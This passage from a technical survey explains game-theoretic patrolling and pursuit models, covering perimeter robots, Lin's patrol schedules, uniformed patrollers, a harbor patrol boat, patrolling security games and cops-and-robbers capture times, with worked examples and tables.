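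The defender's guaranteed chance of catching the second intruder depends on what she knows about the time of the attack. If she knows exactly when it will start, each robot can toss a coin to decide whether to go forward or back, and the robots catch the intruder at least half the time. If she knows only that it will come within a certain period, she can guarantee a chance of 1/2, 1/3 or at least 1/4, depending on when the period starts and how long it lasts.

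If the attack could come at any time, the robots have to regroup without leaving an opening. The quickest way is for each to go straight to its new position, but then an informed intruder can enter a segment that no robot will pass. Randomising the routes does not help if regrouping always takes the same time, because the intruder then knows when every robot will be in its new position. Suppose he starts in the middle of a gap about t/2 steps before that moment. No robot can be much more than t/2 steps from its new position during his attempt, and the gap is longer than t, so none of them can reach him.

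The defender therefore has to randomise the length of the regrouping as well as the routes. Sless Lin and colleagues tested this in ten settings with three to eight robots. While the robots regrouped, the guarantee was 88–98% of its level in normal patrol. The normal guarantee can be low. With 84 segments and an intruder who needs eight steps, it is 0.15 for seven robots and 0.05 for six.

The two intruders in this model know the defender's strategy and see where the robots are when the first attack begins, but they have to choose both targets and both times before then. Sless Lin and colleagues argue that difficult terrain or the need to stay hidden could force them to plan this far ahead. Once the first attack has begun, the second intruder is a committed attacker, so he cannot wait to see how the robots happen to regroup and then pick a segment that one of them has just left.

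## Patrols in uniform and under cover

In one setting, the robots on the fence could catch 92% of intruders who were not watching, but could guarantee only a 43% chance of catching one who was. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2020) describes a perimeter patrol that is equally effective against blind and watching attackers. *Adversarial Patrolling in a Uniform* (Alpern, Chleboun and colleagues, 2022) describes a patrol that can lose three quarters of its chance of catching an attacker when he can see the patroller, a larger loss than the robots'. In both models the attacker goes to his target early and sees a patroller only when she is there, so he knows less than someone who can see the patrol's exact position at all times.

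### Patrollers who go round once

In Lin's game, the defender sends patrollers out from a base on the perimeter. Unlike the robots, they never turn round, and each returns to base after one lap. The defender chooses their departure times, directions and speeds, but the long-run average number of departures per unit of time must equal r. The attacker picks a point, watches patrollers pass it for as long as he likes, and then starts an attack that takes time t. Each patroller who passes during the attack detects it with probability p, independently of the others.

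Every patroller passes every point exactly once, so patrollers pass each point at an average rate of r. The defender gains nothing by varying their directions or speeds. If they all go the same way at the same constant speed, the time gaps between them are the same at every point, and the defender only has to choose the departure times.

An attack that starts at a random moment meets rt patrollers on average. The attacker can always pick a random moment, so no schedule can make every attack meet more than that on average. But the defender can control how much the number varies between attacks. The first patroller to pass adds p to the probability of detection. The second adds p(1 − p), because she matters only if the first missed the attack, and the third adds p(1 − p)². Since each extra patroller adds less, the defender wants the number to vary as little as possible. If p = 0.5 and every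 attack meets exactly one patroller, the defender detects half of all attacks. If each attack instead meets none or two with equal probability, the average is still one, but the defender detects only 37.5%.

Write m for the whole part of rt and f for the fraction left over. The best an attack can meet, from the defender's point of view, is m + 1 patrollers with probability f and m patrollers otherwise. The probability of detection is then

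V = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − p)^m − f(1 − p)^(m+1).

This is an upper limit whether or not the attacker is watching. Lin gives a schedule that reaches it in both cases:

1. Divide time into intervals of length t, and divide each interval into m + 1 equal parts.
2. Send a patroller at the end of each part except the last.
3. At the end of the last part, send a patroller with probability f, and make a new random draw each time.

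Any attack of length t includes each of these m + 1 departure times exactly once, whenever it starts. It therefore meets m patrollers for certain and one more with probability f. The attacker cannot predict from what he has seen whether the extra patroller will come, because the draws are independent.

### Fewer than one patroller per attack

Suppose rt = 0.8 and p = 1, so a patroller never misses an attack in progress. The simplest schedule is to send the first patroller at a random time and another every 1.25t. This catches a blind attacker with probability 0.8. But a watching attacker can start as soon as a patroller has passed and finish 0.25t before the next one arrives.

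The defender could instead send patrollers at random times, as a Poisson process. The attacker then learns nothing by watching, but 45% of attacks meet no patroller, while others meet two or three when one is enough. Lin's schedule sends one patroller with probability 0.8 at the end of each interval of length t.

| Schedule | Meets a blind attacker | Meets a watching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, random start | 0.8 | 0 |
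| Completely random times | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Lin's schedule | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The losses from being observed and from needless caution are both 0. Even spacing does as well as Lin's schedule against a blind attacker, but if the defender chooses it, the loss from ignoring observation is 0.8.

In general, that loss equals f × p × (1 − p)^m, so it shrinks quickly when several patrollers pass during each attack. With rt = 3.2 and p = 0.5, an evenly spaced patrol detects 87.5% of watching attackers, and Lin's schedule detects 88.75%.

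Lin's schedule is fragile, however, because it has a regular rhythm. If the attacker in the first example needs only 0.9t, he can start just after one possible patrol time and finish before the next, so he always succeeds. Completely random patrols would still catch him about half the time. Lin recommends planning for the shortest attack time if some parts of the perimeter are quicker to attack than others.

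The result also depends on the attacker seeing patrollers only as they pass him. If he can see a little way up the road, or has an accomplice there, he knows shortly beforehand whether the next patroller is coming. If she isn't, he can start at once and finish before the following one is due. In the example with rt = 0.8, he would always succeed, after waiting for five intervals on average. Lin suggests accomplices as a subject for future research.

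### Counting the patrollers

The limit on departures in Lin's game applies only in the long run. A defender who knew when the attacker planned to strike could send out as many patrols as she liked until then and stop patrolling afterwards, whatever time he chose. The attacker therefore has no strategy that limits her to V, and the game has a solution only because the defender commits to her schedule first.

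A real defender has a fixed number of patrollers for each shift, so an attacker who counts them can estimate how many are left. Lin also studies this version, with an example in which the defender has 40 patrollers for a 12-hour day, an attack takes 10 minutes, and the attacker can hide for an hour. Suppose again that p = 1. The day has 72 ten-minute intervals, and the defender sends one patroller in each of 40 intervals chosen at random. Her probability of catching an attacker who ignores the patrols is 40/72, or 55.6%.

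An attacker who counts patrollers gains most if he sees one in each of the first five intervals of his hour. That leaves 35 patrollers for the other 67 intervals, so the chance that one comes in the sixth is 35/67, or 52.2%. Even in this unlikely case, counting lowers his risk by only 3.3 percentage points. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the defender's shift gets longer relative to the time the attacker can wait. If the average number of patrollers per attack is a whole number, counting doesn't help, because the defender can space patrollers evenly so that every attack meets the same number.

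### One patroller on a network

*Optimizing Randomized Patrols* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2009) introduced patrolling games, in which a single patroller moves around a network of nodes, such as the rooms of a museum. In each period she stays where she is or moves to a neighbouring node. Before play begins, the attacker chooses a node and m consecutive periods in which to attack it. The patroller wins if she is at that node in at least one of those periods. He is a committed attacker and never sees her.

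With n nodes, the patroller can win with probability at least 1/n by picking a node at random and staying there. She can't guarantee more than m/n, because she visits at most m nodes during an attack that lasts m periods. If the nodes form a ring, she reaches m/n by starting at a random node and circling forever.

As with the robots' steady patrol, an attacker who starts just after the patroller leaves his room beats this patrol whenever m is less than n. *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, an early version of the 2022 paper, describes a real patrol with this weakness. In the 1970s, New York put a uniformed police officer on every subway train, and at first the officers walked back and forth along the length of the ten cars. If an officer takes one period to move to the next car, he is away from an end car for 17 periods at a time, so a mugger who strikes there as soon as he leaves has up to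 17 periods to finish without being interrupted. Against a mugger who needed 17 periods but could not see the officer, the same patrol with a random start would interrupt the mugging at least 17 times in 18, which is the best possible guarantee.

### How long should the attacker wait?

Alpern, Chleboun, Lin and a co-author solve the uniformed game for a patroller with a base and n locations to protect. She can reach any location from her base in one period but must return to base before visiting another, so the network is a star. The attacker waits at one location and chooses how many periods in a row she must be away before he attacks.

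The patroller has no memory, so her choice depends only on where she is now. At her base, she stays for another period with probability b and otherwise picks a location at random. From a location, she always returns to base in the next period, which the researchers prove is optimal.

Take an attack that lasts two periods. The attacker sees that she is absent before he starts, so he fails only if she arrives in the second period, and to do that she has to be at her base in the first. His best delay follows from how likely she is to be there:

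1. In the first period after she leaves him, she is certainly at her base. If he attacks now, she may come straight back.
2. In the second period, she may have gone to another location. If so, she can't reach him in time.
3. In the third period, she may have returned to base from that other location, so the risk rises again.

With ten locations and the best value of b, 0.49, the patroller catches the attacker with probability 5.1% if he starts in the first period, 2.6% in the second and 3.9% in the third. If he waits much longer, the probability settles at about 3.5%. The second period is his best choice whatever b is, so he does not need to know her strategy in detail, unlike the intruder in the example with two doors.

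This delay gives the patroller a reason to linger at her base. If she never does, she is certain to be elsewhere in the second period, and the attacker always succeeds. The last column of this table comes from *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, and the 0.068 follows from the same model.

| Strategy, with ten locations | Meets a blind attacker | Meets a watching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for a blind attacker: never lingers at base | 0.100 | 0 |
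| Prepared for a watching attacker: lingers with probability 0.49 | 0.068 | 0.026 |

The loss from being observed is 0.074, from ignoring observation 0.026, and from needless caution 0.032. These losses are small because one patroller has ten places to protect, but an attacker who watches her reduces her chance of success by almost three quarters.

### The factor of four

When there are many locations, the patroller is at base when the attack starts with probability close to b, and she then chooses the attacker's location with probability (1 − b)/n. She therefore catches him with probability about b(1 − b)/n, which is highest at b = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4n). An invisible patroller who never lingers catches him with probability 1/n, four times as high.

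The effect is much weaker for longer attacks. With 100 locations, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities for memoryless patrollers:

| Length of attack | Invisible patroller | Uniformed patroller | Probability that the uniformed patroller lingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 1.00% | 0.25% | 0.50 |
| 3 periods | 1.50% | 1.00% | 0 |
| 4 periods | 1.99% | 1.09% | 0.20 |
| 5 periods | 2.48% | 1.99% | 0 |

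If the attack lasts an odd number of periods, the uniformed patroller should never linger, and the attacker's delay makes no difference. In a three-period attack, for example, she gets one chance to find him, whether she is at her base or at another location when he starts. She still does worse than an invisible patroller, because an attacker who cannot see her sometimes starts while she is at his location. For odd lengths and many locations, the uniform reduces her chance of success by a fraction 1/m, where m is the length of the attack.

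On other networks, the best time to attack can be later than the second period. On a line of five nodes, when the attack takes two periods, the early version of the paper finds that the attacker should wait at an end until the tenth period of the patroller's absence.

### Why the uniform matters in only one game

Part of the difference comes from how the two models treat time. In the star game, the attacker sees that the patroller is absent and starts in the same period, so the first period of his attack is safe. In Lin's game, the attacker starts without knowing who will pass in the next t units of time, and he is at risk throughout.

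A three-period attack on the star puts the attacker at risk for two periods. A patroller who never lingers visits one randomly chosen location every two periods, so each location has a 1/n chance of being visited each time. This is Lin's schedule with t equal to two periods, and it catches the attacker with probability 1/n however long he delays, as Lin's result would predict.

In a two-period attack, a watching attacker is at risk only in the second period. Suppose the defender could send separate patrollers to the ten locations, making as many visits on average as one patroller who never lingers. Each location would then be visited in one period out of 20 on average. If she decided independently in every period whether to send someone, she would catch a watching attacker 5% of the time, whenever he started. She would catch a blind attacker almost 10% of the time, because he would be at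 risk in both periods. The safe first period therefore accounts for about two thirds of the loss in the star game.

The rest comes from her movement. A single patroller can visit locations only in every other period unless she lingers, and an attacker who has just seen her leave knows which periods those are. She can become less predictable only by lingering, which means fewer visits, so she manages 2.6% rather than 5%.

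The early version of the paper also tested a patroller with a better memory, who remembers whether she has just returned to base or was already there. With three locations and a two-period attack, she lingers at base with probability 0.35 if she has just returned and 0.09 if she was already there. The better memory raises her chance of success from 10.1% to 13.6%, compared with 33% for an invisible patroller.

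No amount of memory can remove the loss, however. Suppose a patrol catches a watching attacker with probability at least v, whatever location and delay he chooses. Then:

1. However long she has been away from a location, she must return to it in the next period with probability at least v. Her absences therefore last at most 1/v periods on average.
2. She must visit each location at least once every 1 + 1/v periods on average, counting the period of the visit.
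3. Each visit takes two periods, including the return to base, so n locations need at least 2n periods.
4. So 1 + 1/v is at least 2n, and v is at most 1/(2n − 1).

With ten locations, that limit is 5.3%, compared with 10% for an invisible patroller. The uniformed patroller can't quite reach 5.3%, because to do so she could never linger, and the attacker could then always succeed by starting in the second period.

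Memory helps a patroller more when the rooms form a ring. With four rooms and a four-period attack, a patroller who remembers which way she was walking can keep circling and catch every attacker, whether or not she is in uniform. One who can't remember has to choose between the two directions at random, and catches only 52%.

### An attacker who stays until she comes

The value of an unpredictable patrol also depends on what the attacker wants. In Yang and colleagues' model, he can keep collecting from a target until the patroller arrives. Suppose ten equally valuable sites each yield 1 per period, the patroller can move between any two sites in one period, and the attacker faces no penalty when caught.

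If she visits the sites in a fixed cycle, a blind attacker collects 5.5 on average, and one who starts just after she leaves his site collects 10. No patrol in which her next move depends only on her current site does better against either attacker. She therefore loses 4.5 more when she is observed, but she loses nothing by planning as if the attacker were blind. If she went to a random site in every period instead, both attackers would collect 10 on average.

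Randomising doesn't help against the watching attacker, because in the long run the defender can't visit every one of ten sites more than once every ten periods. But Yang and colleagues find that randomising becomes useful when the penalty for being caught is high, because the attacker then has to worry that the defender will return early.

The attackers in these models cannot choose not to attack. Alpern, Chleboun and their co-authors suspect that this omission matters, and that police wear uniforms mainly to deter crime, even though a uniform makes it harder to catch someone in the act.

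## A patrol boat in New York Harbor: an attacker who watches and waits

A Coast Guard boat is often in plain sight, whereas a mugger in a subway car sees an officer only when the officer walks in. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial Patrolling Games*, point out that the models behind real patrol schedules, including the Coast Guard's, assume an attacker who knows how often each target is guarded but never sees where the guard is. They define an adversarial patrolling game, in which the attacker sees the patrol's position at every step, knows the probabilities of its next moves, and either strikes or waits.

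Vorobeychik and Singh's *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* includes an example in which one boat patrols five places in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. One of the five is the boat's base, which is worth nothing to an attacker. Two of the other four are worth more than the rest, and the boat cannot go directly between those two.

### The game and the attacker's problem

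The example is a stochastic Stackelberg game, the kind that the Los Angeles researchers simplified by fixing the rider's choice in advance. It has these parts:

1. The state is the boat's position. A sixth state means that the game is over.
2. At each step the boat moves along one of the permitted routes, with probabilities that the defender has committed to and the attacker knows.
3. At the same time, the attacker waits or strikes one place. If he strikes a place that the boat does not reach in that step, he gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. If the boat arrives, both get 0. Either way, the game ends.
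4. Waiting pays nothing, and each step of delay multiplies later payoffs by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.75, a prize one step away is worth 75% of the same prize now.

Suppose the boat's next move depends only on where it is now (researchers call such a rule Markov stationary). The attacker then faces an optimal stopping problem, which means that he only has to decide when to stop waiting. Write H(j) for the value of place j, π(i, j) for the probability that the boat goes from i to j, and V(i) for what the attacker can expect when he sees the boat at i. V(i) is the larger of two numbers:

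- the best he can get by striking now, which is the largest value of H(j) × [1 − π(i, j)] over all places j
- what he can expect by waiting, which is δ times the average of V(j) over the boat's possible next positions.

The attacker gains nothing by remembering the boat's earlier movements, because they do not affect its next one. One of his best plans is therefore a list that pairs each position of the boat with an action, either waiting or striking a particular place.

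A smaller version, with only the base and two targets A and B worth 1 each, is easy to solve by hand. The boat starts at base and goes to A with probability p, to B with probability p, and otherwise stays there. If the attacker strikes A or B at once, he succeeds with probability 1 − p. If he waits until the boat reaches A, he can strike B without risk, because the boat cannot get there in one step.

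At δ = 0.75, if the boat always leaves at once (p = 1/2), the attacker gets 0.5 by striking now and 0.75 by waiting. At p = 1/3, he gets 2/3 by striking now and 0.75 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3 by waiting. A higher p would make waiting more profitable and a lower p would do the same for striking now, so 1/3 is the defender's best choice. The table gives her expected utility for three discount factors. A defender who prepares for a blind attacker sends the boat to A or B at random and leaves it there.

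| Discount factor | Best chance of staying at base, per step | Prepared for blind, meets blind | Prepared for blind, meets watching | Prepared for watching, meets either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | −0.50 | −0.99 | −0.93 |

At δ = 0.99, the loss is 0.43 from being observed, 0.06 from ignoring observation and 0.43 from needless caution. The loss from caution is so large because both attackers know that the boat starts at base. A cautious boat is likely to still be there after the first step, so even an attacker who cannot see it does well by striking at once.

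### Patience and fear of risk

With δ = 1 the attacker loses nothing by waiting, however long he waits, and he always gets 1. *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, 2014) uses the harbor to show why this assumption is dangerous. If the defender believes the attacker is willing to wait forever, every patrol looks equally good to her, including one that never leaves base. Against an attacker whose discount factor is really 0.5, she loses 1 if she keeps the boat at base and 0.5 if she sends it to each of the two best targets half the time.

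Vorobeychik and Singh also made the attacker risk-averse. They replaced each of his payoffs u with 1 − e^(−αu), where a higher α means more risk aversion. At α = 5, a guaranteed prize of 0.5 is worth 0.92 to him, while a 50% chance of a prize of 1 is worth only 0.50. The defender is not risk-averse, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Vorobeychik and Singh computed patrols for discount factors of 0.1, 0.75 and 0.999, each with a risk-neutral attacker and with risk-averse attackers (α of 1 and 5). The more the attacker disliked risk, the more places the boat visited, because uncertainty alone deterred him. This effect faded as the players became more patient. A patient attacker waits until the boat has gone to one of the two best targets and then strikes the other, so he takes hardly any risk. They report how the boat moves but not how much the defender gains, so the results show the direction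 of the effect but not its size.

Finding the best patrol is much harder than finding the attacker's reply to a given one. The equations multiply the boat's movement probabilities by the attacker's future payoffs, and both are unknown. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore allowed each probability to take only a few fixed values, which makes the problem linear except for some yes-or-no variables. In random games with six states, their method took 25 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for a general solver on the exact problem. Its approximate answers were also better, because the general solver often stopped at a poor solution and found none in a fifth of the games. For zero-sum patrolling games, Vorobeychik and colleagues later removed the yes-or-no variables and solved cases with 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds.

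### Rules that forget the past

These methods all look for rules that depend on the boat's present position. The original version of Vorobeychik and Singh's paper included a theorem that the leader in any discounted stochastic game has an optimal rule of this kind. The theorem is false, and the corrected version labels it as false and includes a counterexample from Conitzer.

The counterexample has three states. Play moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 and stays there, whatever the players do.

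- In state 1, only the follower's action matters. If he plays Left, he gains a tiny amount and the leader loses a huge amount M. If he plays Right, neither gets anything.
- In state 2, only the leader's action matters. If she plays Up, the follower loses M. If she plays Down, he loses nothing. Her own payoff is 0 either way.

If the defender's strategy depends only on the current state, she must act the same way in state 2 whatever the attacker did in state 1. He therefore plays Left, and she loses M. If she can remember his move, she commits to playing Up after Left and Down after Right, so he plays Right and she loses nothing. Without that memory, her loss can be arbitrarily large, because M can be any size.

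The proof had two errors. It assumed that a single rule could be best for the leader from every state at once. It also worked backwards from later states to earlier ones, although the leader's plan for state 2 changes what the follower does in state 1.

The theorem does hold for zero-sum games, including the harbour game when the attacker is risk-neutral and the players share a discount factor. Threats don't help the defender in these games, because she already wants to hurt the attacker as much as she can in every state. The theorem also holds when the players have identical payoffs.

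Patrolling games can break the rule even when the players agree on what each target is worth. In an example from Vorobeychik and colleagues, a patroller protects two targets worth 1 each, and can also enter a worthless dead end that she can never leave. Her discount factor is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.9, so she cares almost entirely about the present. She can pay him to wait:

1. For six steps she picks one of the two targets at random, and in the seventh she enters the dead end.
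2. If he strikes at once, he succeeds half the time, which is worth 0.5 to him. A certain success in the seventh step is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so he waits.
3. The attack then costs her 0.1⁶, or one millionth, measured from the start.

A patroller following a position-only rule cannot count steps, so she can't make this offer, and her loss is always much larger. Vorobeychik and colleagues use a shorter plan with two random steps, under which she loses 0.01, and say she loses at least 0.08 under any position-only rule. The 0.08 is too high, since she loses only about 0.017 if she enters the dead end with probability 0.16 at each step. The longer plan shows that their conclusion is still right.

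Vorobeychik, An and colleagues (2012) still list the withdrawn theorem in the summary of their slides, *Stochastic Stackelberg Games, with Applications to Adversarial Patrolling*, although an earlier slide contradicts it for patrolling games. They also give a practical reason to use position-only rules anyway: a patrol would find more complicated rules hard to carry out.

### What a burglar gains by waiting one turn

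Memory matters more when an attack takes several steps, because the attacker cares about where the patrol will be throughout the attack. Gatti's *Game Theoretical Insights in Strategic Patrolling* (2008) gives an example with three houses of equal value. A robbery takes two turns, and a guard checks one house per turn. Every two turns, she draws a new random route of two different houses.

A robber who starts at the same moment as a route escapes with probability 1/3. If he instead waits one turn, sees which house the patroller checks, and robs that one, he escapes with probability 2/3. She is certain to be elsewhere in the next turn, and her new route then starts at his house with probability 1/3.

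In Gatti's solution, the guard picks a house at random each turn. The robber then learns nothing by waiting, and she catches him with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. Gatti states, without giving the proof, that this is the best she can do, but she can do better if she remembers the house she came from. Suppose she never stays in the same house, returns to the previous one with probability 0.618, and otherwise goes to the third. If he robs the house she is in, she catches him by leaving and coming straight back, which has probability 0.618. If he robs the third house, she goes there at once with probability 0.382, or after one turn at the previous house with probability 0.236, for the same total of 0.618. He is even more likely to be caught if he robs the previous house.

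| Guard's patrol | Catches a blind robber | Catches a watching robber |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the houses in a fixed order, from a random start | 0.667 | 0 |
| Draws a house at random every turn | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Returns to the previous house with probability 0.618 | 0.667 | 0.618 |

With this much memory, the loss from being observed is at most 0.05 and the loss from needless caution is 0. If she visits the houses in a fixed order, the loss from ignoring observation is at least 0.618.

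### Patrolling security games

Basilico and colleagues generalised this problem to any map and called the result a patrolling security game. One patroller moves between neighbouring places, and each target takes an intruder a set number of turns to attack. He can wait outside indefinitely, but once he enters, he cannot leave until those turns are up. The defender's utility is the total value of the targets that survive, so it is the same whether she catches him or he never comes. They chose this because a reward for catching intruders could tempt her to leave a target open as bait.

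Sometimes a fixed tour returns to every target before an intruder could finish an attack there, so he stays away however well he knows the tour. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard, but a search program found answers for most random cases with 500 targets, in about 5.5 seconds on average.

A guard may need memory to follow a fixed tour. Consider three rooms in a row, where an intruder needs four turns in either end room and two in the middle one. A guard who walks back and forth always catches him, but in the middle room she must remember which way she was going. If she doesn't, her best choice there is to toss a coin. An intruder who enters an end room as she leaves it escapes if the coin sends her to the other end twice in a row, which has probability 1/4.

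To measure how much a patrol loses without memory, Basilico and colleagues generated maps with 40 to 75 places on which some tour with memory protects everything but no tour without memory does. On these maps, the best patrols that chose each move from the current position alone kept at least 99% of the value that the perfect tour kept. For larger maps, the researchers had to remove places in a way that can rule out the best patrol. The resulting patrols kept at least 86% according to the paper's introduction, or 85% according to its detailed results.

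These percentages are higher than the intruder's failure rate because he can destroy only one target, which leaves the defender most of the total value. In the three-room example, the forgetful guard scores 92% if the rooms are equally valuable, although a quarter of the intruders get through instead of none. With four equally valuable targets, 99% would mean that the intruder succeeds 4% of the time, and 86% that he succeeds 56% of the time.

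A guard who never leaves the most valuable target scores at least 50%, because the intruder can take only one of the other targets, and none of them is worth more. The best position-only patrol therefore also scores at least 50%, and Basilico and colleagues prove that its score can be arbitrarily close to 50% on some maps.

Vorobeychik and colleagues measured the value of memory by the attacker's expected utility instead. In their games, with ten targets and attacks lasting three steps, the attacker got 0.52 when the patrol's rule used only its last position, 0.48 when it used the last two and 0.47 when it used the last three, so one extra step of memory gave most of the benefit. The average computing time rose from 0.3 seconds to 7 seconds and then to 22 minutes.

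Vorobeychik and colleagues also found that Basilico and colleagues' equations do not always give the best position-only patrol, even for the infinitely patient attacker they were written for. In zero-sum games with one-step attacks, Vorobeychik and colleagues' method left the attacker with a lower payoff, although the gap shrank as the number of targets grew from 5 to 20. They attribute the gap to unnecessary constraints in the equations that exclude some good patrols. This doesn't undermine the 99% figure, because Basilico and colleagues measured it against complete protection.

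Later solvers have handled attackers with more freedom, such as one who can stay and keep collecting until the patroller arrives. Yang and colleagues offer four methods for this case. Each balances returning to valuable sites quickly against being unpredictable, and a single setting controls the balance. One method finds the best fixed schedule, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of sites. Another trains a neural network to build the tours. On artificial maps and real crime data, the attacker collected less against these methods than against earlier ones.

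### An attacker who has to learn the patrol

The attackers so far know the patrol's probabilities exactly. *A Patrolling Game for Adversaries with Limited Observation Time* (Asghar, 2018) models an intruder who starts out not knowing them. He watches the patrol for a limited time and estimates how likely each move is. He then either chooses a target and where the patroller must be when he attacks it, or leaves without attacking. The defender knows only the probability distribution of how long he watches.

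For each possible attack, the attacker takes his estimated payoff and subtracts a penalty for how uncertain the estimate is. If the best result is positive, he attacks. The defender can protect herself with a patrol that is hard to attack or one that is hard to learn. Moves with nearly even odds take longest to learn. To estimate a 50% chance to within about ten percentage points, the attacker needs to see about 100 moves from the same place, compared with about 36 for a 90% chance.

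The airport attacker who watched for a few days had a similar problem, but he had to attack somewhere. A hard-to-learn patrol is valuable here because the intruder can leave, and it works only against a cautious intruder. One who ignores uncertainty will attack whenever his estimate is positive, however rough it is.

Even an approximate solution is hard to compute. Suppose an attack takes exactly as many turns as there are places on the map. If a tour visits every place exactly once and returns to its start, the defender can repeat it and lose nothing. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard. Any method guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best loss would also decide this, because a fixed factor times zero is still zero. Asghar therefore uses a search that improves the patrol step by step and may stop at one that is not the best.

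### Adding the future to today's payoffs

In all these games, the attacker's current choice depends on what he can expect later. In *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott study a case where this dependence reduces to simple addition. A defender protects several assets for a fixed number of periods. In each period she chooses coverage probabilities, and the attacker sees those probabilities but not the guards' actual positions before he strikes one asset. The asset survives if it is guarded and is otherwise lost for the rest of the game.

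The state is the set of surviving assets. To solve the game, start with the last period, which is an ordinary one-shot security game, and work backwards. In any earlier period, add the discounted future value of the assets that would survive to each payoff:

- If the attacker strikes an unguarded asset, he gets its immediate payoff plus the future value of the game without that asset.
- If he strikes a guarded one, he gets the immediate payoff of a failed attack plus the future value of the game with all the present assets.

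The defender's payoffs change in the same way. Each period then has exactly the form of a static security game, and the usual methods solve it.

This reduction works only under several conditions. There must be a last period to start from. The defender must choose afresh in each period, so she can't commit in advance to a threat like the one in Conitzer's example. The guards must be able to go anywhere in each period, whatever they did before. A patrol boat can't, so its position would have to be part of the state. Finally, both sides must know all the payoffs and see which assets survive. Even then, 20 assets give about a million possible states.

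Taking future periods into account can reverse how a guard affects the attacker. Iqbal and colleagues give an example with three assets, two periods, one guard and no discounting. Striking asset 1 gives the attacker a payoff of 1 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. Striking asset 2 or 3 gives him 4 if it is unguarded and −7 if it is guarded. If he destroys asset 1 in the first period, he has to strike asset 2 or 3 in the second. The guard is at each of them half the time, so the attacker expects to lose 1.5.

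| Attack on asset 1 in the first period | Now | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Guarded | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The attacker would rather find asset 1 guarded, because it then remains an easy target for the second period. In a single-period game, the defender would guard the three assets with probabilities 38%, 31% and 31%. With two periods, she leaves asset 1 unguarded, guards each of the other two with probability 45%, and keeps the guard idle the remaining 10% of the time. If the players discount the second period, she switches to this policy once the discount factor passes 26/55, about 0.47.

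The reversal happens because the attacker must strike in every period. The reduction would still hold if he could wait, since waiting is just one more action, whose payoff is the future value alone. But an attacker who could wait would never accept an expected loss of 1.5. In the example, the defender would then use all her capacity, guarding asset 1 with probability 35% and each of the others with probability 32%. Iqbal and colleagues searched several thousand random games of this size in which the attacker could wait, and found no reversals. They consider forced attacks realistic for an army already committed to battle, but not for poachers or illegal fishing crews, who can stay at home.

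## Chasing a moving evader on a graph

The attacker in New York Harbor appears directly at his target, but an evader inside a network has to travel through the same places as his pursuer and may have to keep moving to stay free. The standard model is the game of cops and robbers. The cops choose their starting places, then the robber chooses his, and the two sides take turns, cops first. A player can stay put or move to a neighbouring place. The game ends when a cop and the robber are in the same place. In the original version, all the players can see each other.

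The defender here is the pursuer, and she wants a short capture time, the average number of turns until she catches the evader. The losses from being observed, ignoring observation and needless caution are therefore measured in extra turns.

### A drunk robber and a deliberate one

Kehagias, Mitsche and Prałat (2012), in *Cops and Invisible Robbers*, study cops who cannot see the robber until they catch him. They compare a drunk robber with an adversarial one. The drunk robber starts at a random vertex and moves to a random neighbouring vertex on every turn, so he is a random attacker who moves. The adversarial robber knows the cops' strategy, sees where they are and tries to stay free for as long as possible, so he is an adaptive attacker. The cost of drunkenness is the capture time for the adversarial robber divided by the capture time for the drunk one.

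One of the examples is small enough to work by hand. It has one cop and a hub with four surrounding rooms, each with a door only to the hub.

To catch the drunk robber, the cop waits in the hub. With probability 1/5 he starts there and is caught at once. Otherwise his first move takes him into the hub, so the expected capture time is 4/5 of a turn.

An adversarial robber would respond by staying in his room forever. The cop does better to start in a random room and visit the others in random order, returning through the hub each time. The robber sees where she starts and hides in one of the other three rooms, which she reaches on turn 2, 4 or 6, an average of 4. Leaving his room doesn't help him, because the hub is the only way out and she is either in it or about to return to it. She cannot do better, since he picks his room at random and each new room takes her two turns. The cost of drunkenness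 is therefore 4 ÷ (4/5) = 5. With N rooms it is N + 1.

Unlike the drunk robber, this one tries to escape and can see the cop. A robber who tried to escape but couldn't see her would also hide in a random room, possibly the one where she starts, so she would reach him on turn 0, 2, 4 or 6, for an average of 3.

| Cop's strategy | Drunk robber | Blind adversarial robber | Watching adversarial robber |
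|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the hub | 0.8 | never | never |
| Searches the rooms in random order | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |

The loss from being observed is only one turn, however many rooms there are. Most of the cost of drunkenness comes from the drunk robber's failure to hide. The random search works as well against him as waiting in the hub, so a cop loses nothing here by preparing for the harder opponent.

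### How to calculate capture times

For the drunk robber, the cop faces a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. She keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each place where he might be, and updates it every turn:

1. At the start, every place has the same probability.
2. When she moves to a place and doesn't find him, she sets its probability to zero and scales up the others.
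3. She then divides the probability of each place equally among its neighbours, because he moves at random.
4. If he hasn't walked into her, she rules out her own place again and scales up the rest.

The pursuer looks for the route with the lowest expected capture time. She has no need to randomise because the evader isn't trying to anticipate her moves. Even so, the algorithms available in 2012 could not solve this problem on networks of moderate size.

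The adversarial robber's moves depend on the cop's, so she cannot update her belief about his position without knowing his strategy. Kehagias and colleagues model this case as a zero-sum game and prove that it has a value. They first stop the game after m turns, which leaves each player a finite number of plans and guarantees that the shortened game has a value. That value never falls as m grows, and it is bounded because even cops who move at random catch the robber in a finite average time, provided there are enough of them to catch a robber they can see. The values therefore converge to the value of the full game. The proof gives the cops an optimal strategy, but it gives the robber only strategies that come as close to optimal as he likes.

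### How the network changes the ratio

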